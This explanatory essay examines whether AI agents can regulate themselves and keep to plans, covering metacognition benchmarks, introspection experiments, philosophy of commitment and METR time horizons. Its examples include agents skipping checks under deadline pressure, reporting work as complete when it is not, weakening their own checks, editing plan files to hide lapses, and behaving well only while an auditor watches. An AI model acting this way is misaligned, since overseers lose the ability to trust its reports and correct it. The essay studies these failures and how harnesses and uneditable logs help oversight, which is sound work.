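Training can change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. After training, it named its highest-utility option in 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6%, so most of the link between its preferences and its free answers remained. But the researchers chose the new preferences and trained them in, so the change didn't come from the model assessing its old preferences and judging them inadequate.

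Trained preferences might still be a model's own. As Millgram points out, children pick up their policies from parents, friends and television. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* reports wide agreement that brainwashing undermines self-government but none on exactly why, so it is hard to say whether training is more like upbringing or brainwashing. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* argues that theories on which a desire becomes one's own when a higher-level state approves it can't distinguish desires that merely happen to be one's own from those one would need in order to be autonomous. For example, a developer could train a model both to want speed and to approve of wanting it.

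Only watching an agent work can show whether endorsement changes its conduct. One small, discouraging example comes from experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, in which a coding agent tried to restrain its own search for results but still favoured significant ones. The attempt may have reduced the bias, but it didn't eliminate it.

Watson's objection applies to language-model agents, where a note that safety matters more than speed is one more piece of text in the context window, alongside the manager's complaint. The note functions as a policy if it reliably determines how much the complaint counts, even in later sessions, but if it only sometimes outweighs the complaint, it is just another competing consideration.

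Researchers could test this more directly with agents than with people, because they can run copies of an agent from the same starting point. Suppose the migrating agent reviews its first week and concludes that it gave the deadline too much weight. Some copies would begin the second week with that review, some with no review, and some with a version altered to reach the opposite conclusion. All the copies would face the same pressure to skip checks.

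If the copies with the original review behaved just like those with none, the endorsement would have no effect on behavior. If every copy obeyed whatever review it found, its behavior would depend on the notes, but its own assessment of its goals might contribute very little. It would be more impressive if the agent followed the original review and questioned the altered one because it could see from the record of the first week that the altered review's conclusion didn't follow.

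## Can AI systems regulate themselves?

Suppose the migrating agent reviews its first week, concludes that it skipped too many checks, and then skips the next one. It has noticed a problem with its own work but hasn't acted on it. In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens related these two abilities in a model where a lower level does the task and a higher level oversees it. Monitoring carries information about the task up to the higher level, and control carries adjustments back down. Cacioli (2026) explains in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* that control can also occur without monitoring. For example, an agent could routinely redo all its work without ever finding out which parts were wrong.

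In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) count keeping track of something as monitoring only if the system can use the result to evaluate or control what it does.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways monitoring can be accurate, calibration and sensitivity. An agent is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. It is sensitive if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the migrating agent converts 100 invoices, gets 80 right and reports 80% confidence in each. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 20 invoices that need fixing.

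### Is another hour of thinking worth it?

Deciding whether to reopen a plan is one case of a broader problem for control, which is how long to think. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied the cost and value of computation in general. In its simplest form, the idea is:

$$\text{value of thinking} = \text{expected gain from a better choice} - \text{cost of thinking}$$

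Suppose the migrating agent can copy the invoices in two ways. The bulk method takes 16 hours if the old server can handle the load and 32 hours if it can't. The agent thinks there is a one in four chance that the server can't, so it expects the bulk method to take 20 hours on average. The gentler method always takes 24 hours. If the agent has to choose now, it should choose the bulk method.

Now suppose that the agent could find out for certain whether the server can bear the load by studying its logs. Three times in four it would stay with the bulk method and take 16 hours. Otherwise it would switch to the gentler method and take 24. The average is 18 hours, so studying the logs saves two hours. The agent should do it if it takes one hour but not if it takes three. (As with measuring the damage to a plan, it should skip the work altogether if the result couldn't change its choice.)

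This calculation depends on good monitoring. If the agent is overconfident and puts the chance of trouble at one in twenty, it will expect checking the logs to save only 0.4 hours, so it won't check them. It could also overrate its own analysis. If it would spot only half of the cases in which the server will struggle, the real saving is one hour, which is no more than the time the work takes. An agent with a sound rule for control can therefore still think too little or too much if it misjudges itself.

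Language models seem to be weak at regulating their own effort. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that models have limited ability to estimate what more effort on a problem would achieve, or to decide when to move on. Some designers give the decision to a separate component. In *MetaCtrl* (2026), a controller decides at intervals whether a reasoning model should continue as before, be more concise, go almost straight to the answer or stop. The controller acts by adding a sentence to the model's context, so even "stop" depends on the model following an instruction to finish.

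### What models did with their own scores

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether language models act on what they know about their limits. The benchmark covers 16 models and four levels of ability. At the first level, a model judges how likely it is to answer a question correctly. The second level tests whether such judgements carry over to other subjects, and the third tests whether the model can predict its results on tasks that combine two subjects. The models did badly at the third level. On 112 combined tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73%, while its accuracy was below 54%.

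At the fourth level, the model has to use its self-knowledge to decide what to do. The main experiment here had 597 tasks, each with two parts from different subjects, such as arithmetic and social reasoning. Wang had already measured each model's accuracy by subject and generally counted a subject as weak if the model scored below its own median. The model could answer a part alone, use a tool or pass the part on. A confident failure was a part in a weak subject that the model answered alone and got wrong:

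$$\text{confident failure rate} = \frac{\text{weak-subject parts answered alone and wrong}}{\text{all weak-subject parts}}$$

Wang ran the tasks under four conditions. The models first worked without any information about their abilities, then with their own scores, and then with the scores and instructions on how to use them. In the fourth condition, an outside program used the scores to decide which parts the model could answer.

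| Condition | Confident failure rate | Parts answered alone | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 89.8% | 36% |
| Own scores | 0.605 | 84.7% | 37% |
| Scores and instructions | 0.514 | 76.5% | 38% |
| Limits enforced from outside | 0.143 | 45.7% | 46% |

(The failure rates are averages for 16 models on their weak subjects. The other columns cover 11 models and all subjects.)

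Showing the models their scores made no significant difference. Wang concludes that safer agents need outside control more than better self-knowledge, and that only outside constraint is effective. The second claim is too strong, because the instructions also lowered the failure rate by a statistically significant amount.

A bigger problem is that a part the model passes on can't count as a confident failure, so taking work away from the model lowers the rate even if the program chooses the wrong parts to take. Suppose a model answers 100 weak-subject parts and gets 60 wrong. A program that took away 76 of them at random would leave the model with 24, of which about 14 would be wrong. The rate would fall from 0.60 to 0.14, almost exactly as it did in the experiment. In a separate comparison, the program passed on everything in a weak subject, so the rate necessarily fell to zero.

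The last column of the table, accuracy on the parts the models kept, is a fairer test because random delegation would leave it unchanged. Under the outside program, this accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, so the program picked out harder parts to some extent. When the models had only scores and instructions, they passed on more work, but their accuracy on the rest hardly changed. The instructions seem to have made them more cautious without making them much better at judging when caution was needed. This supports Wang's view that the models made poor use of their scores better than the headline figure does.

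Passing work on also helps only if the recipient can do it. When Wang checked 540 parts that had gone to people or tools, about half of the answers were right. With a helper this accurate, the outside program raised overall success from 37% to 47%. Passing on the same share of parts at random would have raised it to about 44%, so roughly six of the ten points came from the helper being better than the models, and only four from choosing which parts to pass on.

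Most of the models were already old or small when Wang tested them in early 2026, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model among them. Models from late 2026 are far more capable and may use the same scores better.

### Keeping an answer or withdrawing it

Cacioli tested 20 models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 524 questions in six areas. After each answer, the model had to say whether it would keep or withdraw it, and whether it would bet on it. The main measure compares how often a model withdraws wrong answers with how often it withdraws right ones:

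$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 points. A model that keeps or withdraws all its answers scores zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 39.4 points, but ranked ninth in accuracy. GLM-5 ranked first in accuracy and ninth on this measure. Four Gemini models and one Qwen model kept almost all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, even though nearly all of them were right.

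The correlation between models' accuracy and self-monitoring was 0.16, so the two were almost unrelated, although Cacioli describes their rankings as largely inverted. Anyone choosing a model for an agent therefore can't tell much from its accuracy about whether it will flag its own mistakes.

A low score is harder to interpret. In Cacioli's view, the behaviour of the models that kept everything is consistent with monitoring without control. But a model would also behave this way if it never noticed its mistakes or simply tended to say "keep". The groupings are also fragile, since moving the cut-offs by five points would reclassify about half of the models.

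In another part of the test, models had to decide before answering whether they wanted help. A right answer earned one mark without a hint and half a mark with one, and declining to answer earned a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered without a hint 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers but don't regulate themselves in advance. The value of thinking suggests a different reading. An answer given with a hint earns at most half a mark, so a model should answer without one whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.91 marks per question, so it may have been right to ask for help so rarely.

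### Can a model observe its own states?

These tests judge monitoring by what a model does with its answers. Other researchers have asked whether models can introspect, meaning report on their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as writing in capitals, to a model's activity while it ran, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

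*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no version of this test can mislead, because the injection may just make the model more inclined to say yes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by injecting a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text and asking the model to name the place or answer "none". Three small open models named the right place 44% to 66% of the time, while guessing among the ten places would give 10%. However, they also named a place in 11% to 37% of runs without an injection. The researchers had also selected the concepts that worked best in earlier trials.

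Zou and colleagues then traced how the models did it. One small group of components affected whether a model reported anything, and another helped determine which place it named. Resetting the first group to its normal state could suppress the report even though the second group still carried information about the place. A model can therefore contain information about its own state that does not appear in its answer.

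Researchers disagree about whether any of this is self-monitoring. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but asks whether they represent their own states or just react to something irregular, as they might to an odd word in a text. Training can raise detection to 95.5%, but it may do so by creating a mechanism for that one task. A model may also fail to report a state that clearly affects it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state associated with pain that changed a model's behaviour. They could train the model to name the state without error, but its reports hardly differed from those in control runs when it had no such training.

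The evidence about decisions is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-5 could report how much weight it had given to different factors about as well as people can, whereas the older GPT-4o couldn't. An agent with this ability might notice that it was giving a deadline more weight than its policy allowed.

Introspection would do little to help the agent catch the surnames it cut off during the migration, because the evidence is in the database. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. People often check such results out of habit, but designers have to build the checks into an agent.

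### Commitment under changing constraints

An agent may regulate itself well in ordinary conditions but stop when the work gets harder. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) bases an account of commitment on what happens when conditions change. He focuses on normative commitments, which an agent can hold even while failing to live up to them. For example, someone can be committed to fighting climate change while doing too little about it.

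Fleig-Goldstein defines a constraint as any fact about a system that makes a goal harder for it to achieve, such as a small memory or a misleading message in its context. A system has a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if it changes its approach as its constraints change, so that it always does as well as its current constraints allow. He argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment to the goal.

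Suppose the migrating agent's goal is to lose no data, and it checks each table by comparing every name with the original. An agent with this capacity will compare the names in batches if the firm halves its memory. If the firm gives it a second machine, it will compare the addresses too. A script that only counts records will keep doing so in both cases.

The argument for sufficiency is that commitment means persisting through setbacks and improving where possible, and a system with this capacity does both. The argument for necessity is that a system that gives up as soon as things get difficult had at most a flimsy aspiration. Fleig-Goldstein adds that intentions in Bratman's sense require the same two abilities, since an agent must keep pursuing its plan despite obstacles and fill in its details as opportunities arise.

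He also allows for degrees of commitment. An agent that skips checks only when it runs out of memory is more committed than one that also skips them whenever a manager complains. If the second agent skipped them only when a manager complained, the account wouldn't rank the two.

Frankfurt's two drug addicts are a hard test of the sufficiency claim. Suppose both get the drug however many obstacles other people put in their way. The unwilling addict then seems committed to something he hates. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that weak self-control is itself a constraint. He uses this idea to distinguish two vegans who would each eat meat to avoid starving. More self-control would stop the one who thinks this is wrong, but not the one who thinks survival justifies an exception. Likewise, more self-control would stop the unwilling addict from seeking the drug, which shows that his commitment to it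 is limited.

But more self-control would give the wanton no reason to stop, since he doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The account therefore makes him the more committed of the two, although he has never considered whether the drug is worth having. It is hard to see what makes that commitment normative. The capacity seems to show how reliably a system pursues an end, but a system can have it without ever assessing the end.

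It is also doubtful that full commitment requires doing as well as the available resources allow. A clerk might work all night to protect the firm's records but never learn to use a better checking tool. On this account, the clerk's commitment is limited, but the problem looks more like a lack of skill.

Fleig-Goldstein accepts some surprising consequences. A toaster that fetched its own bread and ordered more when it ran out would have a weak commitment to making toast. A machine that recycled only to win people's trust would still be committed to recycling, as a means of deceiving them. A migrating agent that checked its work only because an auditor was watching could pass every test of memory and time. A tester would have to remove the auditor to find the limit of the agent's commitment.

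He also finds limited commitments in language models. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 would often agree, but GPT-4 kept to the right answer. Some image generators drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when the user pointed it out, and then drew another. Such an apology may show that a system monitors its output, but it is poor evidence that the system can control it.

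### Does the surrounding software count?

When a harness checks a model's work and makes it fix mistakes, the agent is arguably regulating itself, because the agent includes the harness as well as the model. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that if someone relies on a notebook as others rely on memory, the notebook is part of that person's thinking. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the harness's stored notes to that notebook. By the same reasoning, a harness that compares the names after each copy and sends any mismatches back for repair gives the whole system both monitoring and control. People also use alarms and checklists, and we usually still say that they are regulating themselves.

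The case for saying no is that the model may be no better at regulating itself than before. If a developer moves it to a harness without the check, it may repeat its mistakes. The developer also chose the limits, and the model may be unable to question them, so they resemble a weight that a programmer wrote into the code. Fleig-Goldstein makes a related point about self-driving cars that work only within mapped areas. People have to judge where such a car is incompetent and take over there, so to that extent it doesn't govern itself.

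The program in Wang's experiment would be a weak example of self-regulation on either view, because it relied on scores from before the tasks began and never checked the answer the model was about to give. Even if we count the program as part of the agent, the combined system controlled its work without monitoring it in progress, whereas the harness that compares names does both.

A firm that wants an AI system to move its records can reasonably judge the system as a whole, since all of it will handle the data. But a developer who plans to put the model in a new harness needs to know what the model can do without its current harness.

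It also matters whether the agent can improve the check. Suppose the migrating agent discovers that comparing names doesn't reveal damaged dates and writes a second comparison for the dates. The check then looks much more like the agent's own. If only the firm's engineers can change it, they are doing part of the regulating. The firm may prefer this, because an agent that can improve its checks can also weaken them.

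## Should an agent keep to a plan when its preferences shift?

An agent may want to abandon a plan even when it has learned nothing new, because it ranks its options differently when the time comes to act. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) describes someone who enjoys wine with dinner and wants to work afterwards. She can work after one glass but not after two. Before dinner she prefers to stop at one, but with the second glass in front of her she briefly prefers to drink it, just this once.

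An agent may also benefit from forming an intention but not from carrying it out. In that case, as when its preferences shift, it needs a reason to do what it decided earlier even though something else looks better now.

### A preference that reverses for an hour

Humans and other animals tend to value a reward more as it gets closer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), experiments suggest that a small early reward can overtake a larger later one in this way. A simple formula with this effect divides a reward's full value *A* by one plus the number of hours *t* until it arrives:

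$$V = \frac{A}{1 + t}$$

Suppose the waiter will offer the second glass at 8 pm, and the diner will finish her work at 11 pm if she refuses it. The glass has a full value of 12, and the finished work has a full value of 30.

| Time | Second glass | Finished work | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pm | 4 | 5 | Work |
| 7 pm | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| 8 pm | 12 | 7.5 | Wine |
| 11 pm | Past | 30 | Work |

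She prefers the wine during the hour before she has to choose. By 11 pm she would rather have the finished work, even if she still values the wine at its full 12. She could have worked all this out at 6 pm.

A naive chooser acts on her current preference and assumes it will last. At 6 pm she plans to refuse wine at dinner, but she takes no precautions and drinks it at 8 pm. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later preferences and plans around them, so she might go to a duller restaurant that serves no wine. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at 6 pm and carries it out at 8 pm, although by then she prefers the wine. Judged by the preferences they shared at 6 pm, the outcome is worth 4 for the naive chooser, 4.5 for the sophisticated chooser and 5 for the resolute chooser.

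*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) observes that an agent seems to do better by her own standards if she resists temptation without giving anything up to bind herself. But at 8 pm, resisting means choosing something she values at 7.5 over something she values at 12. If she won't do that and can't bind herself, being sophisticated only means that she goes to dinner knowing she will give in.

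### Kavka's toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagined an eccentric billionaire who offers someone a million dollars to intend at midnight to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention, and if he has it, the money reaches his bank account hours before the time to drink. He is then free to change his mind. The rules forbid tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill him if he doesn't drink.

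In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are offered a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money is paid in the morning, whether or not you later drink. Many people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but by the afternoon the money will have arrived or not, and drinking will bring only the illness. A sophisticated chooser foresees that he won't drink, so he can't intend to, and he gets nothing. A resolute chooser forms the intention, receives the money and drinks.

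A naive chooser might do best by sincerely intending to drink, collecting the money and then declining to drink. But probably no one who understood the offer could be so naive. A naive chooser would also fail in a version by the philosopher Edward McClennen, discussed by Bratman, in which the machine tests whether the person is able to act on the intention.

Kavka concluded that people can't intend to do something simply because having the intention would benefit them, just as they can't believe something simply because they would like to. Their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, as evidence limits what they can believe. The person in the puzzle has an excellent reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink.

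### Judging the plan as a whole

McClennen and David Gauthier think a rational person could win the million in the toxin case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rational person deliberates in whichever way serves her concerns best. Always choosing the best available action is not the best way to deliberate, since it leaves her without the money.

Gauthier, as quoted in Mintoff's (2002) *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, defends keeping a commitment only if the agent expects to end up better off than if she had never made it. Drinking the toxin qualifies, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. If she learned in the afternoon that the toxin would ruin her health for life, drinking it presumably wouldn't qualify.

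Critics call this kind of resoluteness rule-worship, following a good rule even where breaking it is plainly better. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the charge against people who judge acts by rules and judge the rules by their consequences. Suppose someone on a desert island has made a promise to a dying person, and breaking it would have the best consequences. If good consequences are the only reason for having a rule about promises, it is hard to see why anyone should follow the rule here. Bratman thinks the resolute drinker makes the same mistake. Resoluteness was worth having because it earned him the money, but by the afternoon he keeps the money whether or not he drinks.

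McClennen replied that Bratman's own theory supports drinking the toxin. Bratman defends the habit of not reconsidering plans partly because it helps people coordinate with their later selves, and the toxin case looks like a coordination problem between tonight's self and tomorrow's. Bratman answered that his defence applies only where habit determines whether someone reconsiders. Someone to whom it is obvious that changing the plan is worth the trouble has to reconsider, unless they have reason to distrust their own judgement.

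Bratman seems right about the toxin. Gauthier and McClennen show that it would pay to be the sort of person who drinks, but someone could accept that and still see no reason to drink once the money is safe. But this reply also threatens the case for the diner keeping to her plan, because at 8 pm it is just as obvious to her that she prefers the wine.

### Regret and self-governance

Bratman defended the diner by asking how she would look back on her choice. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare divide his test into two conditions: at the end of the plan, the agent would be glad to have kept to it, and would regret it if she hadn't. The diner passes at 11 pm. The toxin drinker fails because that evening he is ill, drinking earned him no money, and he would not have regretted pouring the toxin away.

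Bratman's 2005 paper starts from a presumption in favour of keeping one's policies, which a clear present preference normally overrides. But planners identify with how they will see things later, so if the diner knows at 8 pm that she would regret the wine at 11 pm, that knowledge can stop her preference from overriding the policy. Bratman allows that regret is sometimes misguided. A person raised to feel guilty about every pleasure might regret a harmless evening off. The result also depends on when the diner looks back, since she may be delighted with the wine at 8.15 and won't care about it in ten years. Her plan for the evening makes 11 pm the natural choice, but someone who doubts that the plan should count could object to using it to choose the time.

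Bratman later put more weight on self-governance over time, which in his 2017 paper requires that a person govern herself at each relevant moment and that her plans connect those moments. He compares this with two people acting together. Suppose someone decides in the morning how to answer difficult questions at an evening interview, and then answers them that way. She fits her thinking at each time to her thinking at the other, much as partners fit their plans to each other. Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens, manages himself successfully but doesn't govern himself while they sing.

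The requirement to govern oneself at each moment makes the diner's case harder. If her outlook at 8 pm favours the wine, she isn't governing herself at that moment when she refuses it, but accepting it breaks the connection with her plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman's more recent work suggests that she may be under rational pressure to change her present preference. If she did, she could satisfy both requirements by refusing the wine, but a strong enough craving might prevent her preference from changing.

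### Leaving the question closed

Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, thinks the diner should avoid comparing the wine with her work in the first place. He defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have. Her resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question of whether to drink just because one of those desires arises. If she reopens it anyway, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may reasonably decide to drink.

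Holton wants to avoid bootstrapping, in which people create a reason to do something merely by deciding to do it. He imagines a god who punishes every correct long division. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or they could avoid long division, which would only be inconvenient. Leaving a resolution closed is like avoiding the division. (Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues instead that resolutions do create reasons, much as promises do.)

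Temptation also changes what people believe. The diner might persuade herself at 8 pm that she works well after two glasses. In *Rational Resolve* (2004), Holton argues that a resolute person can rationally keep closed both the question of what to do and the question of what is best, so the new belief never forms.

Holton thinks that anyone who reconsiders a resolution to drink the toxin should decide not to drink, but it is less clear whether they should reconsider it. The resolution has already served its purpose, which is a reason to reconsider, but it was meant to overcome the very desire to avoid illness that now prompts the rethink. If people could get food only by intending pointless suffering, it would be sensible for parents to teach their children never to reconsider such resolutions, but nobody can form that habit from a single strange offer. The diner also needs a habit of not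 reconsidering, because on Holton's account she has already begun to reconsider once she is deciding whether to do so.

Sceptics doubt that an earlier decision should carry any weight of its own. Hinchman (2015), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, puts their challenge as a question, asking why the agent's outlook at the time of action shouldn't determine what is rational. His own answer is that people who commit themselves expect to be carried along by a story they are part of. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, gives intentions a far more modest role than Bratman does. He and Diana Raffman have also argued that resisting temptation may not require a plan. Someone surfing the web instead of writing a memo doesn't have to stop at a planned moment, as long as they stop in time to finish the memo.

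That fits long projects in which no single lapse matters. The diner could serve her career well by refusing the second glass on enough evenings, no matter which ones. But it doesn't help her tonight, when one more glass will keep her from working for the rest of the evening. A strict sceptic can only advise her to avoid the temptation in advance, for example by choosing a restaurant without wine.

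### A bolder rule for machines

In the migration, a manager's complaint about the deadline could have the same effect as the second glass. The agent knew complaints would come and had decided to run its checks anyway, but once the complaint is in its context, saving an hour seems more important to it than avoiding repairs.

Bratman judges general habits by their long-run results, and particular acts by whether they come from good habits, except where breaking the habit is obviously better. He attributes to McClennen a two-level view without that exception. Bratman rejects this view for people, because the same person would have to justify a habit by its results and then follow it when the results plainly favoured breaking it. In 1992 he conjectured that designers of artificial planners may not need the exception, because the designers choose the habits by their results and the machine only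 has to follow them.

Suppose the migrating agent comes under pressure to skip a check a hundred times. In 95 cases running the check saves two hours overall, and in the other five it wastes three. Compared with always skipping, a rule of never skipping saves 190 hours and wastes 15, for a net gain of 175. If the rule allowed an exception when skipping seemed obviously right, the agent would avoid the five wasteful checks. But if the pressure also led it to skip 20 useful checks, it would gain only 150 hours. If it skipped only five useful ones, it would gain 180, and the exception would be worth having. Bratman also thinks that whether the machine's habits should include an exception depends on the consequences.

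The conjecture fits a language-model agent less well than it fits the planning systems of 1992. Bratman calls an agent reflective if it seeks to justify both its rules and its particular acts. A language model can read an instruction never to skip checks, work out why the firm gave it, and conclude that the reason doesn't apply today. It could then justify breaking the rule much as a person would. The bolder view therefore suits a rule enforced by the harness better than an instruction to the model.

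If others can read an artificial agent's files, it could face something like the toxin offer without a brain scanner. Suppose the second agent will rewrite the invoice screens early if the migrating agent intends to spend Sunday testing them. By Sunday the screens are finished, and testing them would only delay the migrating agent's own work. A line in its plan file is weak evidence that it will follow through, because it could delete the line on Saturday. Holton discusses similar exchanges between people, and recommends that they develop a tendency not to reopen such agreements and let others see it. An engineer can achieve this more directly by locking the Sunday testing into the harness.

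Kavka's rules forbid outside arrangements of that kind, but an engineer doesn't have to follow them. If the harness is part of the agent, the lock arguably makes the agent resolute. If the agent is only the model, the lock constrains it from outside, as the ropes constrained Ulysses at the mast.

### Copies, resets and editable memory

McClennen describes resoluteness as a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman objects that the earlier self is gone by the time the later one acts, and so can't respond if the later self breaks the bargain. Software can get around this. An engineer could save the migrating agent's state on day eight, run the saved copy on day eleven, and require its approval before the agent skips a check. Copies could also make the regret test less speculative. One copy would skip the check and another would run it, and the engineer could compare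 how each judged its choice a week later. (Their answers might depend on how the engineer worded the question.)

A reset may end a temptation, because a new session that doesn't contain the complaint may return to the old ranking. The diner can't restore their 6 pm preferences this way. But if the session that skips the check leaves no record of its choice, later sessions can repair the damage without knowing there was a choice to regret. If memory is editable, the tempted session could also rewrite the policy in the plan file, and the next session would find no sign that anyone had broken it. People rationalise their lapses too, but they can't usually replace the whole record. A log that the agent can't edit would help.

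Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic doubt about whether one agent persists to keep or break the plan. They argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, stay the same agent within and across sessions, and be consistent in its descriptions and actions. Language-model agents struggle to meet these conditions because the underlying model keeps no memory between runs, deals with the world only through text, and may respond differently to the same prompt or a slightly reworded one. Adding the earlier conversation to the context helps, but the agent's apparent persistence then depends on whoever selects or summarises that history.

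These facts don't rule out self-governance over time in Bratman's sense. He describes ties between plans that refer to one another and shape later thought, and a plan file could provide those ties if the agent reliably acted on it in later sessions. A more serious problem is that if an engineer writes the summary for each new session, the engineer partly decides what the agent remains committed to. An agent that starts a session from notes may also need a reason to follow a plan made in another session, and Bratman's comparison with partners acting together then applies almost literally.

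Random variation in an agent's choices can also look like temptation. An agent run twice from the same saved state might skip a check in one run and perform it in the other, even though its ranking of the options hasn't changed. An engineer would need many runs to tell a shift in preference from ordinary variation. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring properties such as persistence before, during and after deployment.

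An agent should sometimes accept a real shift in its preferences instead of treating it as a temptation. The manager may have the authority to decide that the deadline now matters more than a few damaged records, and if so, the agent should change its ranking. An engineer could remove the complaint from the context of a copy of the agent and see whether the old ranking returned. If it did, the shift depended on the complaint, but removing a legitimate instruction would have the same effect. Someone at the firm therefore has to decide whether the manager was entitled to change the priorities. A lock that made the agent ignore every complaint would also block the ones it should obey.

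## How well do AI agents plan and stay on course over long tasks?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best agents had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. They found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. If the database migration would take a skilled person two working weeks, it is about three times as long as the 27-hour tasks.

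### Timing people, then models

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the standard method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Next, an agent attempts each task six times and a program scores the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original model of the results like this:

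$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people *t* minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If α is 4.9 and β is 0.7, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same agent has about an 80% chance on a 32-minute task and a 20% chance on one of eight and a half hours. A firm that needs the agent to succeed four times in five should therefore plan around tasks that take people half an hour rather than two hours.

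GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of roughly that length. It succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. METR had no usable human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in its earlier set, so it used an expert's estimate for those. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the new tasks would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

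Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks get only a little harder for AI systems as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and then get steadily harder again. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller achievement than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

### What a 27-hour horizon says about planning

Each of METR's long tasks is a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. One example is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem that an agent can understand only if it remembers the earlier attempts. To finish such a task, an agent has to use earlier results in later steps, which is at least part of planning.

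But the score records only whether the agent finished. An agent that settles on a method and works out the steps gets the same mark as one that tries things until the tests pass. The horizon also measures how difficult the task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so success on a task that takes a person 27 hours doesn't necessarily show that an agent can stick to a plan for that long, let alone for two weeks.

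In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of how its original tasks differ from ordinary work. None involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake had severe consequences in very few. In the migration, by contrast, an agent that deleted the old customer table too early might be unable to restore it. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because the benchmark tracks real gains on difficult software tasks, but the differences METR lists do limit what it can show about commitment.

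METR has since added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

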